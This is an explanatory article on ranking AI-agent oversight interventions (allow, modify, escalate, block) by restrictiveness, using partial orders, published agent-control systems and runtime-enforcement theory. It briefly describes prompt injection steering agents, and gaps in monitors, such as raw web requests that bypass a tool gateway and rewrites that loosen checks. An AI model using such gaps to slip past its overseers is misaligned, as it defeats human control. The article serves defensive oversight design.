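# Ranking AI Oversight Interventions by Restrictiveness When Some Cannot Be Compared

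## What an oversight layer can do with an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that can use software functions, called tools, to send email, query a database, edit files or move money. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and fills in its parameters. Other software then carries out the call. An oversight layer is software outside the agent that intercepts each proposed action before it is carried out and determines what happens to it.

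An oversight layer can allow an agent's proposed action, change it, hold it for human review, or block it. These responses are called interventions, and a rule that assigns one to every proposed action is an oversight policy. Designers usually rank interventions on one scale from lenient to strict. For some pairs, such as changing an action and holding it for review, it is hard to say which is stricter, or whether they can be compared at all.

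Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use "oversight layer" more broadly, to include the human overseers and the organisation around them. The narrower sense, which covers only software, is more useful for ranking what the software does.

### Where the layer sits and what it receives

The check sits outside the agent because the agent may be mistaken or manipulated. A document the agent reads can contain hidden instructions (prompt injection), and the model may follow them using the credentials of the person it works for. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for software of this kind, therefore treats the model and the code around it as untrusted and places the check at the point where a decision becomes an operation on another system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group*,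 which Errico co-chairs, now develops the specification as an open, vendor-neutral document.

The layer is often a gateway or proxy in front of the tools, an arrangement that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Such a gateway can stop an agent from sending a message even if the agent was allowed to read the data in it. But it misses calls that bypass it, such as a raw web request from the agent's own code. A monitor in the operating system's kernel is much harder to evade, but it detects only low-level events, such as a network connection and some written bytes, which aren't labeled as an email to a particular person.

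Claude Code, a coding agent, allows checks at another point. It runs user-defined checks, called hooks, after the model has filled in a tool's parameters and before the tool runs. These hooks still miss some inputs. By default, a file that the user adds to a prompt with an @ sign arrives without a tool call, so these hooks don't run.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to send the company's outside auditor the quarter's orders. The agent finds a file that holds the order list and also account numbers, and it proposes to email the whole file. Errico writes an action as a bundle of six items,

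a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts).

For this email, the tool *t* is the mail system and the operation *op* is "send". The parameters *p* are the auditor's address, the message and the attachment. The identity *id* records which employee, service account and agent session the request came from, and *ts* is the time. The context *ctx* holds the session history: what the employee originally asked for, what the agent has done since, and the sensitivity of the data it has read.

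Conventional permission checks lack that last item. A company may permit an agent to read a customer table and to email a partner, but an agent that does one and then the other can leak the table. One of Errico's sample rules denies any email to an address outside the company once the session has accessed personal data. That rule would stop the email to the auditor if the layer classified account numbers as personal data.

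The oversight layer returns a decision, usually with a reason and sometimes with conditions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference architecture for systems of many agents, pairs every outcome with a set of obligations, which may be empty. For the email, the layer could then return "allow, and keep a full record". The system must also define what a missing answer means. In Claude Code, if a hook returns nothing, the call continues to the ordinary permission checks without the hook's approval.

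### Four interventions, one email

**Allow** runs the action as proposed. The auditor gets the order list and the account numbers, just as if no layer existed.

**Modify** runs a changed version of the action. The layer removes the account numbers and sends the rest immediately, without human review. How well this protects the data depends on whether the change catches everything sensitive. Strands Agents' *Interventions*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building agents, includes a sample that replaces US Social Security numbers in outgoing email with the word "redacted". The sample searches only the message body, so numbers in an attached file, like the one meant for the auditor, would still be sent.

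**Escalate** holds the action until a person decides, and nothing leaves the company in the meantime. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person for approval while the agent is running. The simplest ones take a yes or a no. Many also let the person make the answer permanent, so one click on "always allow" also approves later emails. LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets the person edit the action's parameters before approving it. After an email is escalated, the auditor may therefore receive the full file, a trimmed file, or nothing. Errico recommends counting it as a refusal if nobody responds in time.

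**Block** means that the action does not run and nothing goes to the auditor. The layer often tells the agent why, and the agent may try something else, such as a second email with a shorter attachment. The layer judges that separately, as a new proposed action.

### How published lists differ

Few real systems offer exactly these four. *Faramesh* (2026), a control system for agents, has only permit, defer and deny, so it cannot alter an action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* comes closest, with allow, deny, modify and approve. It uses "approve" for an action that still needs someone's approval, which makes it a form of escalate.

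AARM and Strands have five decisions each. Most of them map cleanly onto the four.

| Intervention | What happens to the email | AARM | Strands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The whole file goes out | Allow | Proceed |
| Modify | The file goes out without account numbers | Modify | Transform |
| Escalate | The email waits for a person | Step-up | Confirm |
| Block | Nothing goes out | Deny | Deny; Guide (with advice to the agent) |
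| No exact match | The email waits for more information | Defer | (none) |

Errico intends AARM's defer for cases where the layer cannot yet reach a confident answer. It applies when a rule refers to information that the session does not yet contain, when two rules of equal priority conflict, or when a confidence score falls below a set threshold. For example, the layer might defer the auditor's email because a scan of the attachment has not finished. Any action that depends on the email's result must then wait, while unrelated work should continue.

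If a person resolves the deferral, it works like escalate. If software resolves it, the deferral was only a pause before some other decision. If time runs out, the oversight layer must deny the action. Defer's place among the four interventions therefore depends on how the wait ends.

In Strands, Guide is a kind of block. According to *strands.interventions.actions*, Strands Agents' reference page for the five decisions, it cancels a proposed tool call and gives the model feedback. For the email, the feedback might be to leave out the account numbers. If the agent complies, the auditor gets the same trimmed file that modify would have produced, one step later. But the agent might do something different, and in either case the original call never runs.

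If a developer supplies the person's answer to a Confirm in advance, the agent never pauses. If that answer is "yes", the Confirm amounts to allow.

The same word can also cover different mechanisms. *Faramesh* uses "defer" for any suspension, including one that waits for human approval. In Claude Code, whose four decisions are allow, deny, ask and defer, "defer" ends the agent's turn with the tool call still pending, so that an outside program can collect an answer and resume the session later. This works only when a program is running the agent without an interactive user; in an interactive session, Claude Code logs a warning and ignores the decision. Claude Code can also modify actions, but it does so through a separate field that carries the rewritten input, not through one of the four decisions.

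*ElephantBroker* (2026), a system that supplies agents with memory and safety checks, uses yet another set of four levels, from full autonomy through "inform" and "approve first" to "hard stop". Under "inform", the agent proceeds and the system logs the action for later review. For the email, this has the same effect as allow. AARM needs no such level because it requires a signed record of every action, whatever the decision.

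### Why people rank interventions

One reason is that checks can disagree. The auditor's address may be on a list of approved recipients, so one check returns "allow". A scanner finds the account numbers and returns "modify". A third rule requires a person to review anything sent outside the company. The layer has to combine these results into one outcome. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a model, lists many places where such conflicts can arise, including deny rules, hooks, automatic checkers and approval requests.

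When checks on an action return different answers, a common solution is to apply the strictest one, as *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does. This requires knowing which answer is strictest. In Strands Agents, the order of precedence is deny, confirm, guide, transform, proceed. In Claude Code, it is deny, defer, ask, allow.

People also need an order when they turn a risk score into an action. Errico suggests measuring how far an agent has strayed from its task by the distance

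d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ)),

where r₀ is the user's original request and aₙ the current action. The function "embed" turns each into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar meanings point in similar directions, and the cosine measures how closely the two directions agree. A distance near 0 means that the action closely matches the request. In one of Errico's examples, a user asks for a sales summary for the company's leadership and the agent tries to email customer data to an outside partner; the sample record shows a distance of 0.72. When drift passes a threshold, the layer defers the action, asks a person, or denies it, depending on the risk. Errico prescribes no universal thresholds and leaves each deployment to calibrate its own. Scores lie along a line, and it is tempting to lay the interventions along a line beside them, as published strictness scales do.

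The remaining job is comparing policies. Suppose the company used to escalate every email that carried an attachment to an outsider. Reviewers fell behind, so the company now strips out account numbers automatically and sends the rest of each email. Whether the new policy is stricter for the auditor's email depends entirely on how modify compares with escalate.

### Total orders, partial orders and ties

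The vocabulary for such comparisons comes from order theory, a branch of mathematics. For example, suppose one rug is "at least as big as" another if it can completely cover it. A rug of 3 by 4 metres is then at least as big as one of 2 by 3 metres. But a runner of 1 by 6 metres and a rug of 2 by 3 metres can't cover each other, because the runner is too narrow and the rug is too short. Neither is at least as big as the other, so they are **incomparable**.

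A ranking that may leave some pairs unordered in this way is a **partial order**. It must still satisfy three rules. Every size covers itself. If one size covers a second and the second covers a third, the first covers the third. If two sizes cover each other, they are the same size.

A **total order** follows the same rules and orders every pair. A shop that sold only runners one metre wide would have a total order, because the longer of any two different lengths always covers the shorter.

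Being incomparable is different from being equal, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the shop ranks its stock by floor area instead. The runner and the 2-by-3 rug are both six square metres, so they **tie**, meaning each counts as at least as big as the other. (A partial order does not allow two different items to tie; mathematicians call the looser kind of ranking that does a preorder.) If the runner is lengthened to seven metres, it ranks above the rug by area, but the two are still incomparable by the covering rule because neither can cover the other.

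This distinction affects the answer to the board member's question. If modify and escalate tie, replacing one with the other left the company's policy for this email as strict as before. If they are incomparable, the new policy is neither stricter nor looser than the old one, nor equally strict. Whether the two interventions tie, are incomparable, or differ in strictness depends on what "more restrictive" means.

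## Defining "more restrictive" and deriving the order

To call one thing stricter than another, we need some respect in which to compare them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) describe comparisons of value as having three terms: A compared with B with respect to V. Two careers may be hard to rank by the sense of purpose they bring but easy to rank by financial stability. Similarly, a manager who fears leaked account numbers and one who fears unsupervised agents will disagree about whether modify or escalate is stricter.

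To derive an order, start by choosing the criteria. For each criterion, list what every intervention lets happen, and then compare the lists. On that criterion, intervention *x* is at least as restrictive as *y* if everything *x* lets happen, *y* also lets happen. Writing Lᵢ(x) for the set of outcomes that *x* lets happen under criterion *i*, the condition is

Lᵢ(x) ⊆ Lᵢ(y),

where ⊆ means "is a subset of, or equal to".

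Intervention *x* is **more restrictive** than intervention *y* over several criteria if it is at least as restrictive on all of them and more restrictive on at least one. If *x* is more restrictive on one criterion and *y* on another, they are incomparable. If their sets match on every criterion, they tie.

This test is demanding, so it leaves some interventions unranked. If one intervention sends the auditor only the order list and another sends only the account numbers, neither is stricter, because neither set of outcomes contains the other. Counting outcomes would not rank them either, since each lets one thing out. The advantage of the test is that its result does not depend on how much anyone minds each outcome. If *x* lets through only part of what *y* does, then *x* is stricter whether a person worries about the order list or the account numbers. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance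 Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) uses set inclusion in the same way to order the plans of a whole enforcement system.

### The email on two criteria

The email to the auditor has two parts that matter, the order list and the account numbers. Two criteria match the two managers' worries:

- **Possible outcomes** are the parts that could reach the auditor at all, with or without a person's approval.
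- **Unreviewed outcomes** are the parts that could reach the auditor without a human decision.

The derivation below is original. It assumes that modify removes every account number and that a reviewer can only approve the email as it stands or refuse it.

| Intervention | Possible outcomes | Unreviewed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Order list, account numbers | Order list, account numbers |
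| Modify | Order list | Order list |
| Escalate | Order list, account numbers | Nothing |
| Block | Nothing | Nothing |

Modify and escalate swap places depending on whether we rank interventions by their possible outcomes or by their unreviewed outcomes. Modify is stricter than escalate if we look only at possible outcomes, because a reviewer might approve the whole file, and for the same reason escalate ties with allow. If we look only at unreviewed outcomes, escalate is stricter than modify and ties with block, because nothing leaves until somebody decides. Either criterion alone would give a designer a single scale with one tie.

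Under both criteria, allow is the least restrictive of the four interventions and block is the most restrictive. Escalate is stricter than allow because it matches allow on possible outcomes and is stricter on unreviewed ones. Five of the six pairs can be ordered, all except modify and escalate. Both fall between allow and block, but they cannot be ranked against each other.

So when the company replaced human review with automatic removal, it made its policy for this email neither stricter nor looser. It gave up human control over the order list but made sure the account numbers stay inside the company.

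That assurance depends on the removal working. If the filter skips attachments, as the Strands Agents sample does, the account numbers belong in both of modify's cells in the table. Modify then ties with allow, and escalate is stricter than modify. The same holds for a filter that misses one number in a thousand, because the sets record what could happen, not how often. A designer who wants the ranking to reflect that a filter usually works needs a criterion based on probabilities, and has to defend it separately.

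### Removing and substituting

Modify ranks above allow in the table because it only takes something away, but many modifications replace what they remove. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of a tool call that contains a sensitive identifier. The oversight layer replaces the identifier with a token that refers to the real value without containing it.

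Suppose the layer does this to the account numbers. The auditor now receives the order list and a set of tokens. Allow would have sent the order list and the numbers, but no tokens. Neither set contains the other, so this kind of modify is incomparable even with allow. It is also incomparable with escalate, but it still ranks below block, because block sends the empty set, which is a subset of every set.

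Whether a harmless token counts as a new outcome depends largely on how the designer describes outcomes. If outcomes are pieces of information that the auditor learns, replacing a number with the word "redacted" adds none, since the full file would also have revealed that a number stood there. The redaction is then a removal, so modify is again stricter than allow.

This repair fails for other substitutions. If the layer redirects the email from the auditor to the company's compliance office, that office receives data when it would have received none under allow. With payments, cutting the amount from €900 to €500 is a removal, because every euro that moves would also have moved under the original order. Changing the payee is a substitution, because money reaches an account that the agent never proposed to pay.

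Deleting text from a request is also not always a removal. An edit counts as a removal only if it shrinks the request's set of effects. Suppose an agent asks a database for orders with the condition "third quarter only", and the layer deletes the condition. The database then returns every order the company has. Millstone and colleagues guard against one version of this problem by forbidding write operations from inserting a default value.

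### What an escalation can turn into

Unlike the other three interventions, escalate postpones the choice. Its possible outcomes depend on what the reviewer may do, and published designs differ on this. In *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, Fernandez (2026) lets a supervisor answer only "allow" or "refuse". In Tallam's architecture, the answer can be any of the six responses available to the layer itself: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify, defer or roll back.

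The possible outcomes of escalate are therefore everything that could happen under any answer open to the reviewer. If R is the set of permitted answers, then

L(escalate) = the union of L(r) for every r in R,

where L(r) is the set of outcomes possible under answer *r*. A reviewer who passes the question to someone more senior adds delay but no new outcome, unless the senior person has more answers available.

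For the email, changing the reviewer's options changes the order:

| The reviewer may | Possible outcomes of escalate | Escalate against modify | Escalate against allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the full email or refuse | Order list, account numbers | Incomparable | Stricter |
| Send the trimmed email or refuse | Order list | Stricter | Stricter |
| Rewrite the email freely | Order list, account numbers, anything the reviewer adds | Incomparable | Incomparable |

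If the layer trims the email before showing it to the reviewer, the account numbers cannot be sent, whatever the reviewer decides. Escalate then allows the same possible outcomes as modify but fewer without review, so it ranks as more restrictive than modify, whereas before the two could not be compared.

If a reviewer can rewrite an action freely, allow becomes stricter than rewriting when measured by possible outcomes. The reviewer could attach a second file or copy in another recipient, neither of which the agent proposed. Few people would object to giving a trusted employee this freedom, and a designer may reasonably decide to count only outcomes the agent causes. But that decision changes the criterion, and the designer should state the change.

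A delay before approval can also add outcomes. In Fernandez's model, an approved action runs in the system's state at the time of approval, which may differ from its state when the agent made the request. Suppose the layer stores a link to the order file, and a colleague adds salary data to the file while the email waits. Approval then sends salaries that an immediate "allow" would not have sent. Fernandez proposes checking the action again at approval. Storing a copy of the file with the request would also keep the salaries out of the email.

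If escalating an email shows a person an "always allow" button, that person can exempt later emails from checks, whereas a plain "allow" from the layer leaves the next email to a fresh check. Escalate is stricter than allow for this email alone, but the two may be incomparable when later emails are included.

### Adding more criteria

The two criteria leave out other things people care about, including delay, lost information and whether anyone can undo the result. Adding these as criteria cannot make modify and escalate comparable, because each new criterion is another test that a claim of the form "*x* is at least as restrictive as *y*" must pass. A new test will rule out some claims that held before, but it cannot make a failed claim hold.

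A new criterion can still break a tie. Two interventions tie when each is at least as restrictive as the other, and the new criterion may rule out only one of those two claims. For example, allow and escalate tie when compared on possible outcomes, but also comparing them on unreviewed outcomes breaks the tie.

**Delay** removes one comparison from the order, the one between escalate and block, if a longer wait for an answer counts as more restrictive. The agent gets an answer at once under allow, modify and block, and a blocked agent can try again immediately. Under escalate the agent waits, perhaps for hours, and in Tallam's design it does nothing else in the meantime. Escalate is therefore stricter than block on delay but looser on possible outcomes.

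**Lost information** adds no new ranking in this example. If it means what is bound to be missing even if the reviewer approves, it ranks the interventions exactly as possible outcomes do. If it means what might be missing if the reviewer refuses, it ranks them as unreviewed outcomes do, because allow guarantees both parts, modify guarantees the order list, and escalate and block guarantee nothing.

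**Reversibility** is the most disruptive of the three. One way to account for it is to count only outcomes that nobody can undo. This changes nothing for the email, since, as Tallam notes, nobody can unsend one. It would matter for actions that the layer can roll back, such as some database edits.

Another way is to call an intervention more restrictive if it leaves fewer end results open afterwards. After allow, the auditor permanently has everything. After modify, the auditor has the order list and could still get the account numbers in a second email. After escalate or block, all results remain open, provided that someone can still send a new email. By this measure, allow is the most restrictive of the four, and four of the five comparisons disappear. Only block and escalate keep their order, and adding delay removes that comparison too, so no intervention is more restrictive than any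 other.

The criteria should be chosen carefully, because an order that ranks nothing is useless. Possible and unreviewed outcomes both measure how far the layer limits the agent. Waiting time and closed-off options mostly burden the people who wanted the email sent. A company may change its policy because of those burdens, but it can report them beside the order without including them in the definition of "restrictive".

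### Incomparable, tied or vague

Modify and escalate may not be equally strict even if a team cannot say which is stricter, so giving them the same score could be a mistake. An example from the philosopher Joseph Raz shows how to test for equality. A person is choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be, so the two careers were not equally good.

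Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her general version. Suppose that A is neither better nor worse than B, that A+ is better than A, and that A+ is not better than B. Then A and B are not equally good, because if they were, A+ would also be better than B. Lengthening the runner in the rug shop was a test of this kind.

For interventions, the small change is to make one of them slightly lighter. For example, modify could leave in the last four digits of each account number, which is plainly less restrictive than removing the whole number. If modify and escalate had tied, this lighter version would be less restrictive than escalate. It isn't, because it still withholds most of each number, which a reviewer might release, and still sends the order list without asking anyone.

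When the outcome sets are written down, inclusion already gives this answer. The test is more useful when a team has only its members' judgments. If they still cannot rank the pair after making one option less restrictive, they should not record a tie.

Incomparable pairs also allow a policy to drift. Suppose the company starts by removing account numbers, switches to human review, and a year later switches to removing all but the last four digits. Neither change loosens the policy, because each replaces an intervention with one that is incomparable with it. Yet the final policy is looser than the original. Philosophers raise a similar worry about a person who moves back and forth between law and music, accepting a slightly worse position each time, and ends up much worse off through a series of defensible choices. An auditor who checks only whether each change loosened the policy would miss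 the drift, but would find it by comparing the latest policy with the original.

Critics of the small-improvement test, including John Broome, argue that what looks like incomparability is vagueness. "Bald" is vague because there is no fact about whether some people are bald, even if we count every hair. "Stricter" might be vague in the same way. If it is, the claim that escalate is stricter than modify is neither true nor false, whereas it would be false if the two were incomparable.

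Broome goes further and argues that vagueness and incomparability cannot coexist. The argument relies on the collapsing principle. Roughly, if it is false that B is stricter than A, but not false that A is stricter than B, then A is stricter than B. If a zone of incomparable cases had blurred edges, the cases at the edges would meet this condition, so the principle would turn them into clear cases and make the edges sharp. Since comparisons do have blurred edges, Broome concludes that there is no zone of incomparable cases. But several philosophers have published counterexamples to the principle, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on the argument.

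The vagueness view is quite plausible for the ordinary word "stricter". People use the word without fixing any criteria, and whether "modify" is stricter than "escalate" looks like a borderline case. The view is much less plausible for the relation defined by set inclusion, because once a designer has fixed the criteria and listed the outcomes, there is a definite answer to whether one set contains another.

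The two views also agree on most of what a designer needs. Suppose possible outcomes and unreviewed outcomes are both acceptable ways of making "stricter" precise. A defender of vagueness can then say that a comparison is definitely true if it holds under one of them and the other does not reverse it. This gives the same five comparisons as before and leaves the order of modify and escalate unsettled. On either view, a company that puts modify and escalate on a single scale is choosing where to place them, and further study of the interventions would not remove the need to choose.

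Other critics hold that the comparison has an answer that people do not know. More information would then help, such as a company's measurements of how often its reviewers approve emails in full. But the approval rate shows how much data leaves on average, which is a new criterion, and does not change what each intervention could let happen.

Another, linguistic objection is that comparatives rank every pair as a matter of logic, so either *x* is at least as restrictive as *y* or *y* is at least as restrictive as *x*. If so, "more restrictive" is a poor name for a relation that leaves some pairs unranked. The relation would still be usable under another name, just as "can completely cover" is a legitimate relation between rugs even though sometimes neither of two rugs can cover the other.

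Chang instead concludes from the test that some pairs are comparable even though neither option is better and the two are not equal. She says such options stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par", and gives the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo as an example. The distinction matters for theories of rational choice because she holds that people can justify choosing between options on a par but not between options with no relation. It doesn't affect the order of interventions, where a pair on a par would still count as incomparable.

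### Monitors that delete and monitors that insert

Computer scientists working on runtime enforcement faced a similar question long before AI agents existed. In runtime enforcement, a monitor watches a program's actions as it runs and intervenes when the program is about to break a rule. In the earliest formal models, the monitor could only halt the program. Later models let it delete individual actions or insert new ones.

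Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions by what the monitor can do about them. It can only watch *observable* actions. It can add *insertable* actions, stop *suppressible* ones, and do both only with *controllable* ones. Khoury and Hallé arrange the four classes in a lattice, a partial order in which any two items have a nearest common item above them and a nearest one below them.

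The definitions leave insertable and suppressible unranked, because each gives the monitor a power that the other does not. The resulting lattice has the same shape as the order for the email, with one item at the bottom, one at the top and two unranked items between them. However, a higher place in the lattice means that the monitor has more control, while in the order of interventions it means that the agent's action has fewer possible effects.

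Khoury and Hallé list sending an email as a suppressible action, meaning that a monitor can stop an email but cannot compose one that the program did not request. Their model treats each action as a single unit, so trimming an attachment would mean deleting one email and inserting another. An oversight layer that modifies emails therefore needs more power than one that only blocks them, even though modifying is less restrictive than blocking.

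Comparing the two powers by what they can achieve gives a less clear answer. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares monitors that can halt a program or delete its actions with monitors that can halt it or insert actions. Which rules each kind can enforce depends on what counts as enforcing a rule.

| How the monitor must treat a program that obeys the rule | What the program can do | Which monitor can enforce more rules |
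|---|---|---|
| Pass on each action unchanged before the next one | Anything | Neither; they enforce the same rules |
| Pass on each action unchanged before the next one | Some sequences are impossible | The inserting monitor |
| Preserve the meaning of what the program does | Anything | Incomparable |

In the top row, the extra powers don't let a monitor enforce any more rules. Once a monitor edits a sequence that looks bad so far, it can no longer pass that sequence on unchanged if a later action would have made it legal. Both monitors can therefore enforce only rules whose violations no later action can repair, and a monitor that can only halt the program can enforce those too.

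The middle row applies when, for example, an earlier analysis of the program has ruled out some sequences. Suppose a program acquires a resource, uses it up to twice and always releases it. To enforce a limit of one use, a deleting monitor drops the second use, while an inserting monitor inserts the release and halts the program when it is about to use the resource again. If the rule instead requires at least one use, the inserting monitor can add a missing use, but the deleting monitor cannot. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, under this standard, inserting monitors can enforce everything that deleting monitors can, and more.

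Under the looser standard in the bottom row, each monitor can enforce a rule that the other cannot. One such rule requires users to log in with authentication. An unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one counts as equivalent to the authenticated one alone, but two authenticated logins are not equivalent to one. A deleting monitor can enforce this rule by dropping the unauthenticated login and waiting. An inserting monitor cannot enforce it. It cannot let the unauthenticated login through, because an authenticated one may never follow, and it cannot halt, because an authenticated one may be next. If it inserts an authenticated login itself, the user's own may arrive afterwards and make two.

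The other rule comes from San Francisco's cable cars. A passenger must show a ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. When a passenger boards without showing a ticket, an inserting monitor adds the missing step. A deleting monitor can't accept the boarding, because the passenger might never show a ticket, and can't delete it, because the passenger might be about to show one. A year before these examples appeared, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker had described the result in *More Enforceable Security Policies* as an intuition they hoped to prove.

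A monitor with both powers can enforce any rule of this kind under the looser standard. It holds back the program's actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them together. But this works only if the program can continue while its actions are held back. Khoury and Hallé, quoting later work by Ligatti's group, point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to have sent it.

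## When a single strictness scale is justified

A strictness scale can be nested or declared. In a **nested** scale, each step permits only some of the outcomes that the next less strict step permits, so anyone who lists the outcomes arrives at the same order. In a **declared** scale, the designer sets the order, and the outcomes may not match it. A list such as "block, confirm, allow" could be either kind, so we have to work out what each step permits to tell which it is.

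### A robot that slows down and stops

The clearest nested scale comes from robotics. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a safety monitor for a robot that shares a workspace with people. The monitor sorts each situation into one of four risk levels and responds with one of four actions: continue, reduce speed, protective stop or emergency stop. If the robot moves too fast while a person is at a safe distance, the risk level is "warning" and the robot slows down. Excessive contact force counts as "danger" and triggers a protective stop.

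Rashid assigns the actions severities from 0 to 3. The proof checker Lean 4 then confirms that the monitor always picks the lowest-numbered action its safety policy permits. The proof takes the numbers as given, so it could not have exposed a wrong ranking.

In this case the ranking is easy to justify. Let the outcomes be the speeds at which the robot may move, with v_max as the normal limit and v_low as the reduced one. Continuing permits any speed from 0 to v_max, reducing speed permits any from 0 to v_low, and either kind of stop permits only 0. The sets are nested:

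{0} ⊆ [0, v_low] ⊆ [0, v_max].

The two stops tie on speed but differ in how the robot restarts. On many industrial robots, motion can resume after a protective stop once the hazard has cleared, but after an emergency stop someone must reset the machine by hand. Adding "motion that can follow without a manual reset" as a second criterion makes the emergency stop the stricter of the two and does not reverse any other comparison.

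This scale is the easiest to defend because every action reduces the same quantity. Reducing speed is a kind of modification, but it only removes possible motion, and no reviewer can restore full speed by approving a request. Suppose Rashid added a fifth action, "wait for the operator's permission to continue at full speed". The robot would stand still until the operator answered and might then move at v_max, whereas "reduce speed" keeps it moving slowly without requiring permission. Neither action would be stricter than the other, just as neither escalate nor modify is stricter than the other.

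A stricter action is not always safer. For example, a robot arm that stops while pressing on someone's hand may trap the hand. The nesting only supports a claim about how much the robot is allowed to do.

### Scales for AI agents

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails for applications built from one or more agents. When the guardrails disagree about an action, the system applies the strictest response. From most to least strict, the responses are block, confirmation, reflection and allow. Confirmation pauses the action until the user approves it. Reflection does not block the action but gives the agent feedback so that it can correct course.

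Kachuee and colleagues declare this order and justify it by saying that it makes the result deterministic and avoids the need for another model to settle disagreements. The outcomes also happen to support it. For the email to the auditor, block sends nothing. Confirmation may send the whole file, but only after someone approves. Reflection and allow both send the whole file without approval, so they tie for this email. Reflection can affect only what the agent does next. The order works because MAS-Guard has no response that changes an action, so the pair that cannot be compared never arises.

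With MAS-Guard running, the share of successful attacks across six benchmarks fell from 27.1% to 4.8% for an agent built on GPT-5.6-Terra. This is good evidence for the guardrails but not for the ranking of responses, because the follow-up tests switched groups of guardrails on and off without changing that ranking.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), which describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls, orders its verdicts less completely. The system's five risk levels are in a total order from "none" to "critical", but the definitions of its four verdicts only divide them into two groups. An action can run if the verdict is allow or warn, and it cannot run if the verdict is block or review, although a review may later release it. Unreviewed outcomes give the same division, with escalate tied with block.

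The division is too coarse for AgentTrust, which applies the "highest-severity" verdict when several rules match an action. If one rule returns block and another returns review, both verdicts fall in the same group, so the definitions do not determine which is more severe. Comparing possible outcomes would rank block as more severe, since a reviewer might approve the action.

The 300 scenarios in Yang's first test set have 133 actions to allow, 38 to warn about and 129 to block. The second set has 630 scenarios with the same three labels. Review is never the correct answer in either set, so AgentTrust's accuracy of 95.0% on the first and 96.7% on the second is not evidence of where review belongs on the strictness scale.

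AgentTrust can also suggest a safer version of a command, such as one that gives a file narrower access permissions. These suggestions never change the verdict, so rewriting does not need a place on the strictness scale.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Code, separates the two in a similar way, except that its rewrites take effect. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Hooks reference* still gives the precedence as deny, defer, ask, allow, and a hook can combine the separate rewrite field, "updatedInput", with either allow or ask. If the rewrite removes the account numbers and the user can only approve or refuse, the email has these possible results:

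| Decision | No rewrite | Account numbers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Everything goes out at once | The order list goes out at once |
| Ask | Everything may go out after approval | The order list may go out after approval |
| Deny | Nothing goes out | Nothing goes out |

Moving down or to the right in this table never makes the result less restrictive. "Allow" with a rewrite is modify, and "ask" without one is escalate. These are diagonal from each other, and neither is stricter. Claude Code's precedence ranks only the rows. If one hook returns "allow" with a rewrite and another returns a plain "ask", the decision is "ask" because ask outranks allow, which doesn't require comparing escalate with modify.

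The right-hand column is stricter only if the rewrite removes outcomes. In Claude Code, a rewrite replaces the tool's entire input, so a hook that omits a parameter, such as a database query's date filter, can accidentally make the call less restrictive.

Defer ranks above ask only by declaration. Both hold the tool call until an answer arrives, and both can end with the call running, so they have the same possible outcomes and the same unreviewed outcomes. Defer is sometimes less restrictive. If the model makes several tool calls at once, Claude Code ignores "defer" and sends the deferred call through its ordinary permission checks, which may approve it without asking anyone.

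### Why rollback does not belong on the scale

In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) describe a controller for business commitments such as insurance payouts, with seven responses: allow, monitor, require evidence, escalate, pause, deny and rollback. Their software keeps all seven in one list, but in the paper they exclude rollback from the strictness scale and declare a total order for the other six. They argue that undoing an effect is not a stronger form of refusing a proposal.

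Comparing outcomes leads to the same conclusion. When the controller denies a payment, the money never leaves the account, but when it rolls one back, the money has already left and the recipient may act on it before it returns. Rollback therefore permits more than deny. It also responds to a completed action, while the other six respond to a proposal.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the controller on 42 handwritten cases. In 15 of them, an approval became out of date before the action was complete. For example, an agent approves a $4,800 claim under a rule that sends claims of $5,000 or more to a senior reviewer, but a new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. The controller held 14 of the 15 actions in time and compensated for one that had already taken effect. Bhadane and colleagues warn against combining the two results into a single prevention figure. If the scale ranked rollback as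 the strictest response, the only one of the 15 actions that took effect would count as the most strictly handled.

The remaining six are not fully nested either. "Require evidence" and "pause" both hold an action until something changes, such as a missing document arriving or someone clarifying an unclear rule. The same payment can go out after either one, so the outcomes are no reason to rank one above the other.

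### What a declared order is good for

A system that has to act must be able to rank any two verdicts. For example, an email must be sent, changed, held or blocked, and a declared order always selects one of these.

A single scale also makes audits easy. The controller that Bhadane and colleagues describe records every rule's vote and returns the strictest, so an auditor can check a decision by finding the highest vote in the record. When Bhadane and colleagues replayed each case three times, the records were identical. A new rule can raise the result on the declared scale but never lower it, so a team can add one without rechecking the others. The settings also stay simple. A developer only has to remember the order of four words to predict how Claude Code resolves conflicting hook decisions.

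These are good reasons to fix an order for acting. They do not show that the order measures strictness, because any fixed order has the same advantages. There are 4! = 24 ways to put allow, modify, escalate and block in a line. All 24 would give repeatable, easily audited results, even one that treats allow as the strictest response. Only two of them keep all five comparisons derived for the auditor's email. Reading "<" as "is less restrictive than", they are:

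- allow < modify < escalate < block
- allow < escalate < modify < block

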